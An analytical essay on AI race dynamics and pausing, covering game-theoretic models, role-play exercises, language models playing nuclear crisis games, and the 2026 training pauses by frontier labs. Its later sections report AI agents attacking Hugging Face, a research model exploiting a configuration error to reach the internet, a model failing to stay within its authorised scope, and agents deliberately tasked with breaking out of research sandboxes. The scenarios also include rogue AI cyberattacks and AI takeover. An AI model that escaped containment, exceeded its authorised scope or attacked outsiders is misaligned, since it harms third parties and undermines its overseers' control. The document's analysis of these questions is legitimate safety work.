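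The assumed research share is at least plausible for today. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so about 60% of the total went to research. But one cannot infer from this spending why a laboratory invests so heavily.

Alternatively, the laboratories may think the danger is small. If they put the risk of developing at full speed below about 12%, no value of the contest's sensitivity fits, because discounting and the externality alone would push them past a 50% share. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but they suggest many people in the field may put the full-speed risk near or below 12%. If the laboratories' leaders agree, evidence about the danger might slow development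 more than a smaller prize would.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same total danger in less time, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month is highest at a research share of 16% and falls beyond it. A laboratory whose rivals were at 50% would then do better by slowing almost to a halt or by going as fast as possible, so 50% can't be an equilibrium. This limit is a problem because the median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months.

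Competition still matters despite this failure. When Gan keeps the contest's sensitivity at its original value, laboratories in a nine-month takeoff devote 95% of their computing power to research and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk. Removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap. The basic mechanism therefore still holds, but the model can no longer explain why laboratories would devote only half their computing power to research.

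The productivity of safety research is probably the weakest input, since nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, that strict risk assessments would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and assumes that a one-year pause at the start would achieve the same reduction. But if part of that reduction comes from safer designs or closer monitoring, the model overstates what a year of ordinary safety research achieves.

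At three quarters of the fitted productivity, racing laboratories go to 95% research and the risk rises to 89%, while the common rule still reduces it to about 7%. The case for slowing down together therefore still holds if the productivity estimate is moderately wrong. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

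## Role-play exercises and how they compare with equilibrium models

We can't tell from Gan's model whether rivals would follow a modest pause, because the answer depends on how much they value the prize, which nobody has measured. A role-play exercise gets an answer by having a person play a rival. That person may do something no modeller thought of, but their choices also depend on who they are and on the rules of the exercise.

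There is some evidence that role-play helps predict people's decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's place. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with one another predicted the actual decisions much more accurately. Those researchers could check the forecasts against what happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to advanced AI.

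### A game of governments and companies

Avin and colleagues developed the game Intelligence Rising from free-form sessions in which a facilitator decided the consequences of anything the players tried. In a 2019 version, eight players played the Chinese and American presidents, their defence ministers, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which usually has four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies.

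Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team can take two policy actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or blockading a port, and divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep any of this secret. The facilitator then decides the results of all the actions together, often with dice, taking into account each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

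Research moves through four levels of technology, the last of which is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also spend research capacity on safety. When a team deploys the final technology, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. If the teams have agreed to slow down, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it is complying. Cheating is harder if the teams put more effort into verification.

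### Counts and impressions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that were played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, but only four were for AI companies.

The paper has few comparable counts of what the players did. Facilitators completed a record form for only 17 of the games. The findings come mainly from what three facilitators remembered and agreed on in a structured discussion. These three also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. The table gives their descriptions of how often things happened.

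| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| A team delayed deploying the final technology because of imminent safety concerns | Never |
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| States competed directly, often by nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner | Quite a few games |
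| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly | Few games |
| At least one team secretly broke such an agreement | Usually |

Most agreements can fail even when each team usually keeps its word, so the last row doesn't mean that most teams cheated. If each of four teams independently has an 80% chance of complying, there is a 59% chance that at least one cheats.

The "never" entry is probably the most reliable, because the facilitators offered teams the option to delay in almost every game and would probably remember an exception. If they offered it in 40 independent games, a true rate of delay above about 7% would be hard to reconcile with seeing none. But the games had the same rules and facilitators and similar players, so this limit may not apply to anyone else.

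The racing is weaker evidence, because the designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore overstated the result when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

Publishing research stops the race in Gan's model but did not stop it in the game, perhaps because companies could still compete for researchers and try to deploy first.

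### Why nobody waited at the end

Although no team delayed final deployment, the facilitators say that pausing before AGI often led to better outcomes. A team that has reached the final technology is in a harder position than one that pauses early, because its rivals may deploy on the same turn. Each team that deploys rolls separately for safety, and any failure leads to a bad ending. If each roll has an 80% chance of success and three teams deploy, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. If one team holds back, the chance of avoiding a failure rises to 64%, but that team gives up its chance to win by deploying.

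A known end point may also encourage recklessness. On the last turn, a team can no longer gain from waiting or face retaliation later, as in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. A real company that delays a release is still in business the following month. Ending the game at a random time, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their laboratory race, would help show how much of the haste comes from knowing which turn is the last.

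It is also hard to tell how much the early pauses helped. Groups that agreed to pause may have been more cooperative from the start and might have done well anyway. The facilitators judged how much safer a pause made the technology, so the benefit partly reflects their own views. They also say such caution is perhaps less realistic.

A rival's behaviour in these games depends on what the players know about it. In the early games, many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what a technology executive or the head of an AI laboratory cares about. Later players came mostly from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously, but this may only show how Western participants imagine China.

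### Scripted crises and a planned pause

Some exercises have no rival team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise with 10 to 16 players each. The players act as senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They first face a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

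The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A rival's response to a surprise pause might similarly depend on whether it thought the leader was worried about safety, had run into technical trouble or was bluffing. But the script determines what happens next, so the exercise can't show how China would react to an American decision. Four runs can also miss common responses. If a quarter of groups would choose a particular response, there is a 32% chance that it wouldn't appear in any of the four runs.

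RAND has run other scenarios more often. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. Girven, a co-author of the report, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. By that standard, an exercise that reveals officials lack a plan is useful even if the crisis never happens.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop games have dealt more directly with a pause. In one game, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause. The pause succeeded and humans stayed in control. In another, China was competent and worried, while the United States and its leading laboratory cared less about the danger. China had less computing power and influence, so it had little to offer the United States, and the AI systems won.

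The contrast suggests that a pause is easier to negotiate when the leader proposes it, because a laggard may accept almost any deal that saves it from losing. But these were only two games, and the second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively.

### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. Over 329 turns, they chose among 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

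On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The more aggressive side gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but lost four of six with deadlines. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

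The change also misled GPT-5.2's opponents. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Its earlier conduct was a poor guide to how it would respond in a new situation, which is the general difficulty with predicting off-path behaviour.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training might make models readier to escalate than to give way. The scoring must also have mattered, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss and the two could never both gain by holding back. Developers facing a shared danger can both gain by holding back, at least in the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma.

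Even a count of outcomes can mislead. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but Gemini chose it only once, and no other model chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Opponents saw the result but couldn't tell that it was an accident.

The study shows that these models can play long games and give reasons for their moves. It doesn't show that they play as people would, because no people played the same games. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

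The results are even harder to apply to companies. Payne's game has no customers, regulators or third competitor. A player can also win it with a nuclear strike, whereas neither firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models gains from a disaster. The effect of deadlines may be the most useful lesson for designers of AI race simulations. They could test whether a model that matches a rival's pause in an open-ended game still does so when another company is about to release.

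### If the leader pauses

The table compares how each method would answer the question "What happens if the leader pauses?" The last column refers to simulations like Payne's.

| | Equilibrium model | Written scenario | Role-play | Language-model players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rival's response | Assumed payoffs and beliefs | The writers' judgement | The person playing the rival | The model's training and instructions |
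| What stays fixed | Payoffs, possible moves and information | Events before the branch | Rules and starting situation | Rules, instructions and model version |
| Can others reproduce it? | Yes, from the same assumptions | They can check the argument, but may write another story | Only as a pattern over many games | Only as a pattern, while the same model is available |
| Can new moves appear? | No | Yes, if the writers think of them | Yes, if the facilitator allows them | Only those on Payne's list |
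| What would show it wrong? | A faulty proof, or evidence against an assumption | A rival acting against the interests in the story | Better-informed players responding differently | People responding differently in the same game |

These methods have produced different results for AI races, partly because they were applied to different kinds of pause. A rational rival stops in *Racing to Ruin*, where the pause is visible and permanent, but China keeps racing in *AI 2027*, where the pause is neither visible nor permanent. In Intelligence Rising, teams sometimes agree to slow down and then continue in secret. A fair comparison would apply every method to a pause of the same length and visibility, with the same gap between the competitors.

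Separating the effects of a pause from the effects of its causes is also easier in a model than in a role-play exercise. A modeller can make the leader pause and hold everything else fixed. A facilitator could come close by secretly telling the leader to pause in a random half of the games, as an experimenter could in a laboratory race. The rival would have to guess why the leader paused, as a real competitor would.

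Such an experiment would need many games. If rivals matched the pause in 14 games out of 20, the estimated rate of matching would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. More games would narrow that interval but would not correct for differences between the players and the people who run AI companies.

A real rival's response to a real pause would be the most important check, but a single case would rarely settle much. If a rival kept racing after a verified stop, Fudenberg and Koh's proof would still be correct, but one of the model's assumptions might be wrong for that industry, for example if the rival thought the danger was small. One refusal would also be consistent with an exercise that predicted a rival would match the pause 70% of the time. We would learn more if researchers asked players or experts beforehand to predict the response and explain their reasoning.

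### Joining the methods

Exercises can suggest moves and beliefs for a model to include. Intelligence Rising points to at least three moves missing from *Racing to Ruin*: stealing a rival's technology, continuing in secret after promising to stop, and attacking the front-runner. Theft could matter a lot for a pause, because a leader that stops training still has its best model, and a rival that steals it could catch up without doing the research.

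Researchers can then use the model to check whether the players' behaviour makes sense given their incentives. Suppose the runner-up gets 0 if the leader deploys first, 2 if it attacks before that can happen, and 3 if the leader really has paused. If the runner-up thinks the pause is real with probability q, waiting is worth 3q, so it should attack when q is below two thirds.

A facilitator could ask the players acting as the runner-up to estimate q before they decide whether to attack. If they put q at 50% and attacked, the attack would be a best response to their beliefs, and better verification might prevent it. If they put q at 90% and attacked anyway, either the assumed payoffs would be wrong or the players would have made a mistake, and interviews after the game could help to tell which.

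Fernández Domingos and Han combined the two methods on a small scale by comparing people's choices in their laboratory race with formal models. RAND has published exercises as well as Root's formal games, but the cyberattack exercise has no active rival, so it can't supply the rival responses that those games need.

Researchers can also use a model to test a remedy that an exercise suggests. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that good outcomes often require an agreement to protect each state's autonomy, whoever deploys first. Suppose such an agreement raises the runner-up's payoff when beaten from 0 to 1. Waiting is then worth 3q + (1 − q), so the runner-up should wait if q is above one half, where previously q had to be above two thirds.

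The leader's promise works only if the leader would keep it after winning. If the leader would then get 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it, the promise is not credible under subgame perfection, and the runner-up should again require q above two thirds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise this problem and say that only very robust technical and institutional measures could give states enough confidence. Players in a role-play may accept such a promise more readily than a real government would, because the game ends before the winner has to keep it.

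## The partial pauses of 2026 as evidence

Frontier developers gave their rivals several real pauses to respond to in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in the summer and again in September. Anthropic paused some training and testing in the summer, then postponed its next model in the autumn. All these pauses were partial, most followed incidents, and outsiders usually heard about them late. They are much better evidence of how developers respond to danger than of how they respond to each other.

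### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If every developer adopted this rule, nobody would pause in a close race, however dangerous it became. The rule is also the opposite of a result in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a leader waits for its rival only if its lead is small. Anthropic's rule makes more sense for a company that expects a rival to keep going after catching up.

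In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that this would require the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they have slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Like the remarks at Davos, the proposal is weak evidence of what Anthropic itself would do.

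Amodei added another condition in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. He didn't mention a lead. If Anthropic lost that belief while level with a rival, Amodei's promise would require it to stop, even though the February policy would not require a pause. A competitor could reasonably be unsure what Anthropic would do in that situation.

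### August: halts after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's first halts followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

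OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI said this restraint came at great cost and delayed frontier research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so accepting these losses doesn't show that OpenAI would make sacrifices for a joint slowdown.

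On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had suffered incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe, so its pause may not have been a reply to OpenAI's. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. On that account, both companies were responding to the same danger, and Anthropic might have taken the same steps even if OpenAI had never paused.

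### September: agreement in words

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and AI's growing ability to help build its successors. He said that pacing didn't mean halting training, and he left limits on speed to later coordination among companies and governments. The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Rivals could therefore endorse the proposal or match the promise about evaluators, but they had no slowdown to copy.

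Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluator commitment too. According to The Indian Express, he also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. This suggests that the essay didn't prompt OpenAI to start thinking about it. Alberto notes that Hassabis expressed support.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call but later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow only deployment and leave each company with more models that its rivals couldn't see.

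Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model. A company that takes this view might be cautious about its own products and still ignore a rival's pause.

Alberto recounts that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had combined his call for restraint with support for limits on chip exports, so a Chinese developer that rejected the proposal might have been objecting to the export limits rather than to restraint.

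### What became of the evaluator pledge

Altman's promise on evaluators came closest to reciprocation in 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun and that SecureBio was also one of its evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said they met its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord came between the pledge and the agreements, so OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, keeping its word to the government, or both. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that none of the laboratories is giving evaluators everything it promised, partly because they have intellectual property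 to hide.

The negotiations support this. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and by 8 October it had reportedly changed its position in some of them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

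Both companies worried that evaluators' staff might carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare the two companies' progress.

More than 100 signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and for each company to have several evaluation organisations. If companies meet these conditions, outsiders will have better grounds for believing the next claim of a pause.

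### OpenAI's second pause and the White House Accord

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to this escape, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents during the summer. A rival relying on the news would have had two explanations for the pause.

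OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI arranged to have fixed. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it didn't announce the restart until 23 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For those 22 days, competitors without inside information could have believed that OpenAI was still paused.

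The company also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Cancelling a release sacrifices revenue, but a company can still use what it learned in building the model.

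Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the next day: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It provides little evidence about reciprocity, because all six signed together at the president's invitation and we can't tell which of them would have accepted auditors if the others had refused.

### Anthropic's delay

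On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, giving Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

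Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't ready in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

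Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half that lead. The finished model may be less than six weeks late, though, because research done in the meantime could make training more efficient.

Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI had publicly resumed training, so it wasn't matching a pause by its main rival. Its February policy also didn't obviously require a delay in such a close race. This makes the delay the clearest example in 2026 of a developer moving first. But Anthropic also had private reasons to delay, since better security protects its most valuable property and better alignment improves its product.

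Alongside the delay, Anthropic introduced an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report citing CNBC, notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

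Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If he said yes, that would suggest that better verification could bring Anthropic into a pause. If he said no, that would mean that Anthropic, like the firms in a deadlock game, would prefer to continue even if everyone else was willing to stop.

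### What rivals had a chance to respond to

A rival can respond to a pause only after hearing about it, and can knowingly take advantage of it only while it believes the pause is still on. The table gives the relevant dates for the four pauses whose timing is clearest.

| Halt | Became public | Ended | End became public | Days both real and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | 18 August | By 18 August | 18 August | 0 |
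| OpenAI's largest planned training run | 18 August | 28 August | September | 10 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 25 September | 1 October | 23 October | 6 |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 30 November | January at the earliest | Not yet | At least 32, if it lasts until January |

Six or ten days is very little time to change a training plan, let alone train a frontier model. Companies may have heard rumours earlier, but no public record shows what they knew.

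Competitors kept releasing models in these months, and the dates show how little that tells us.

| Release | Date | What was public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 12 August | OpenAI had not yet announced its two-week pause |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | OpenAI's two-week pause was over |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | OpenAI's second pause had begun but wasn't public |
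| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | OpenAI's second pause had been public for five days |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 18 November | OpenAI had resumed, and Anthropic's delay wasn't public |

The first two dates come from 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* and *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, the third from Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and the fourth from 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. The last comes from Freedom Bunker, which counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It contrasts these releases with Anthropic's delay and takes them as a sign that Google is not slowing down. But all four came before Amodei announced the delay, so they can't have been a response to it.

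Gemini 4 Argon is the only release in the table that came while a pause was both real and public, and Google must have trained it earlier. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that Google races regardless of its rivals and that it reciprocates. If a company that races regardless would have released the finished model with 90% probability, and a reciprocating one with 80%, the release should raise the observer's estimate that Google races regardless only from 50% to 53%.

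The evidence would be stronger if Google had scheduled a large training run and postponed it after verifying a rival's pause. Suppose a company that races regardless would do that 5% of the time, and a company that reciprocates would do it 40% of the time. The same observer should then put the chance that Google races regardless at only 11%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why future training plans are much better evidence than releases of finished models.

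Continued training also would not prove that a company refuses to cooperate. In the pacing model, a cooperative firm that is behind still races until it has caught up. If Google believed it was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, it might have trained at full speed in the autumn and still been willing to pace later.

### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The incidents create a further difficulty, because a company that slows down after a rival's accident may be responding to the danger rather than to the rival's restraint. Analysts therefore have at least three types of developer to distinguish.

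| What happens | Races regardless | Reciprocates | Responds only to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival pauses without an incident | Keeps to its plan | Slows down | Keeps to its plan |
| An incident occurs but no rival pauses | Keeps to its plan | Keeps to its plan | Slows down |
| The rival resumes | Keeps to its plan | Speeds up again | Waits until its own safeguards are ready |

Most of the halts of 2026 combined the first two rows, so a rival's slowdown would have fitted both the second and third types. Anthropic's delay is closer to a clean example of the first row, provided competitors believe no incident prompted it. If they suspect Anthropic found something alarming, they will take the delay as evidence of danger. A pause on a date fixed in advance, for example by law, would avoid this problem because competitors would learn nothing new about the technology from its timing.

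Researchers would also need to know what the rival had planned. Embedded evaluators could keep dated copies of each company's training schedule and computing budget, then report only whether the company changed them after a competitor paused. This would reveal less than publishing the plans, so companies might accept it more readily. Companies change their plans for many other reasons, so these reports wouldn't show exactly what would have happened without the pause, but reports from several pauses would show whether plans tended to change after a competitor paused.

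OpenAI's late announcement in October may have created a test of whether competitors were holding back because of its pause. From 1 to 23 October, OpenAI was training while outsiders had reason to think it was paused. A competitor holding back because of that pause would have had a reason to speed up only after 23 October, while one waiting for its own safeguards would have resumed whenever they were ready. Competitors' internal records of computing use could show which happened, although OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software on 23 October, which might have changed security work elsewhere.

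Anthropic's 14-day wait could eventually provide more cases than a single long pause, because it applies each time the company trains a model that advances the frontier. If competitors adopted similar waits and shortened them whenever Anthropic did, that would be fairly strong evidence of reciprocity. If they kept their waits after Anthropic dropped its own, they would probably have found waiting worthwhile for other reasons.
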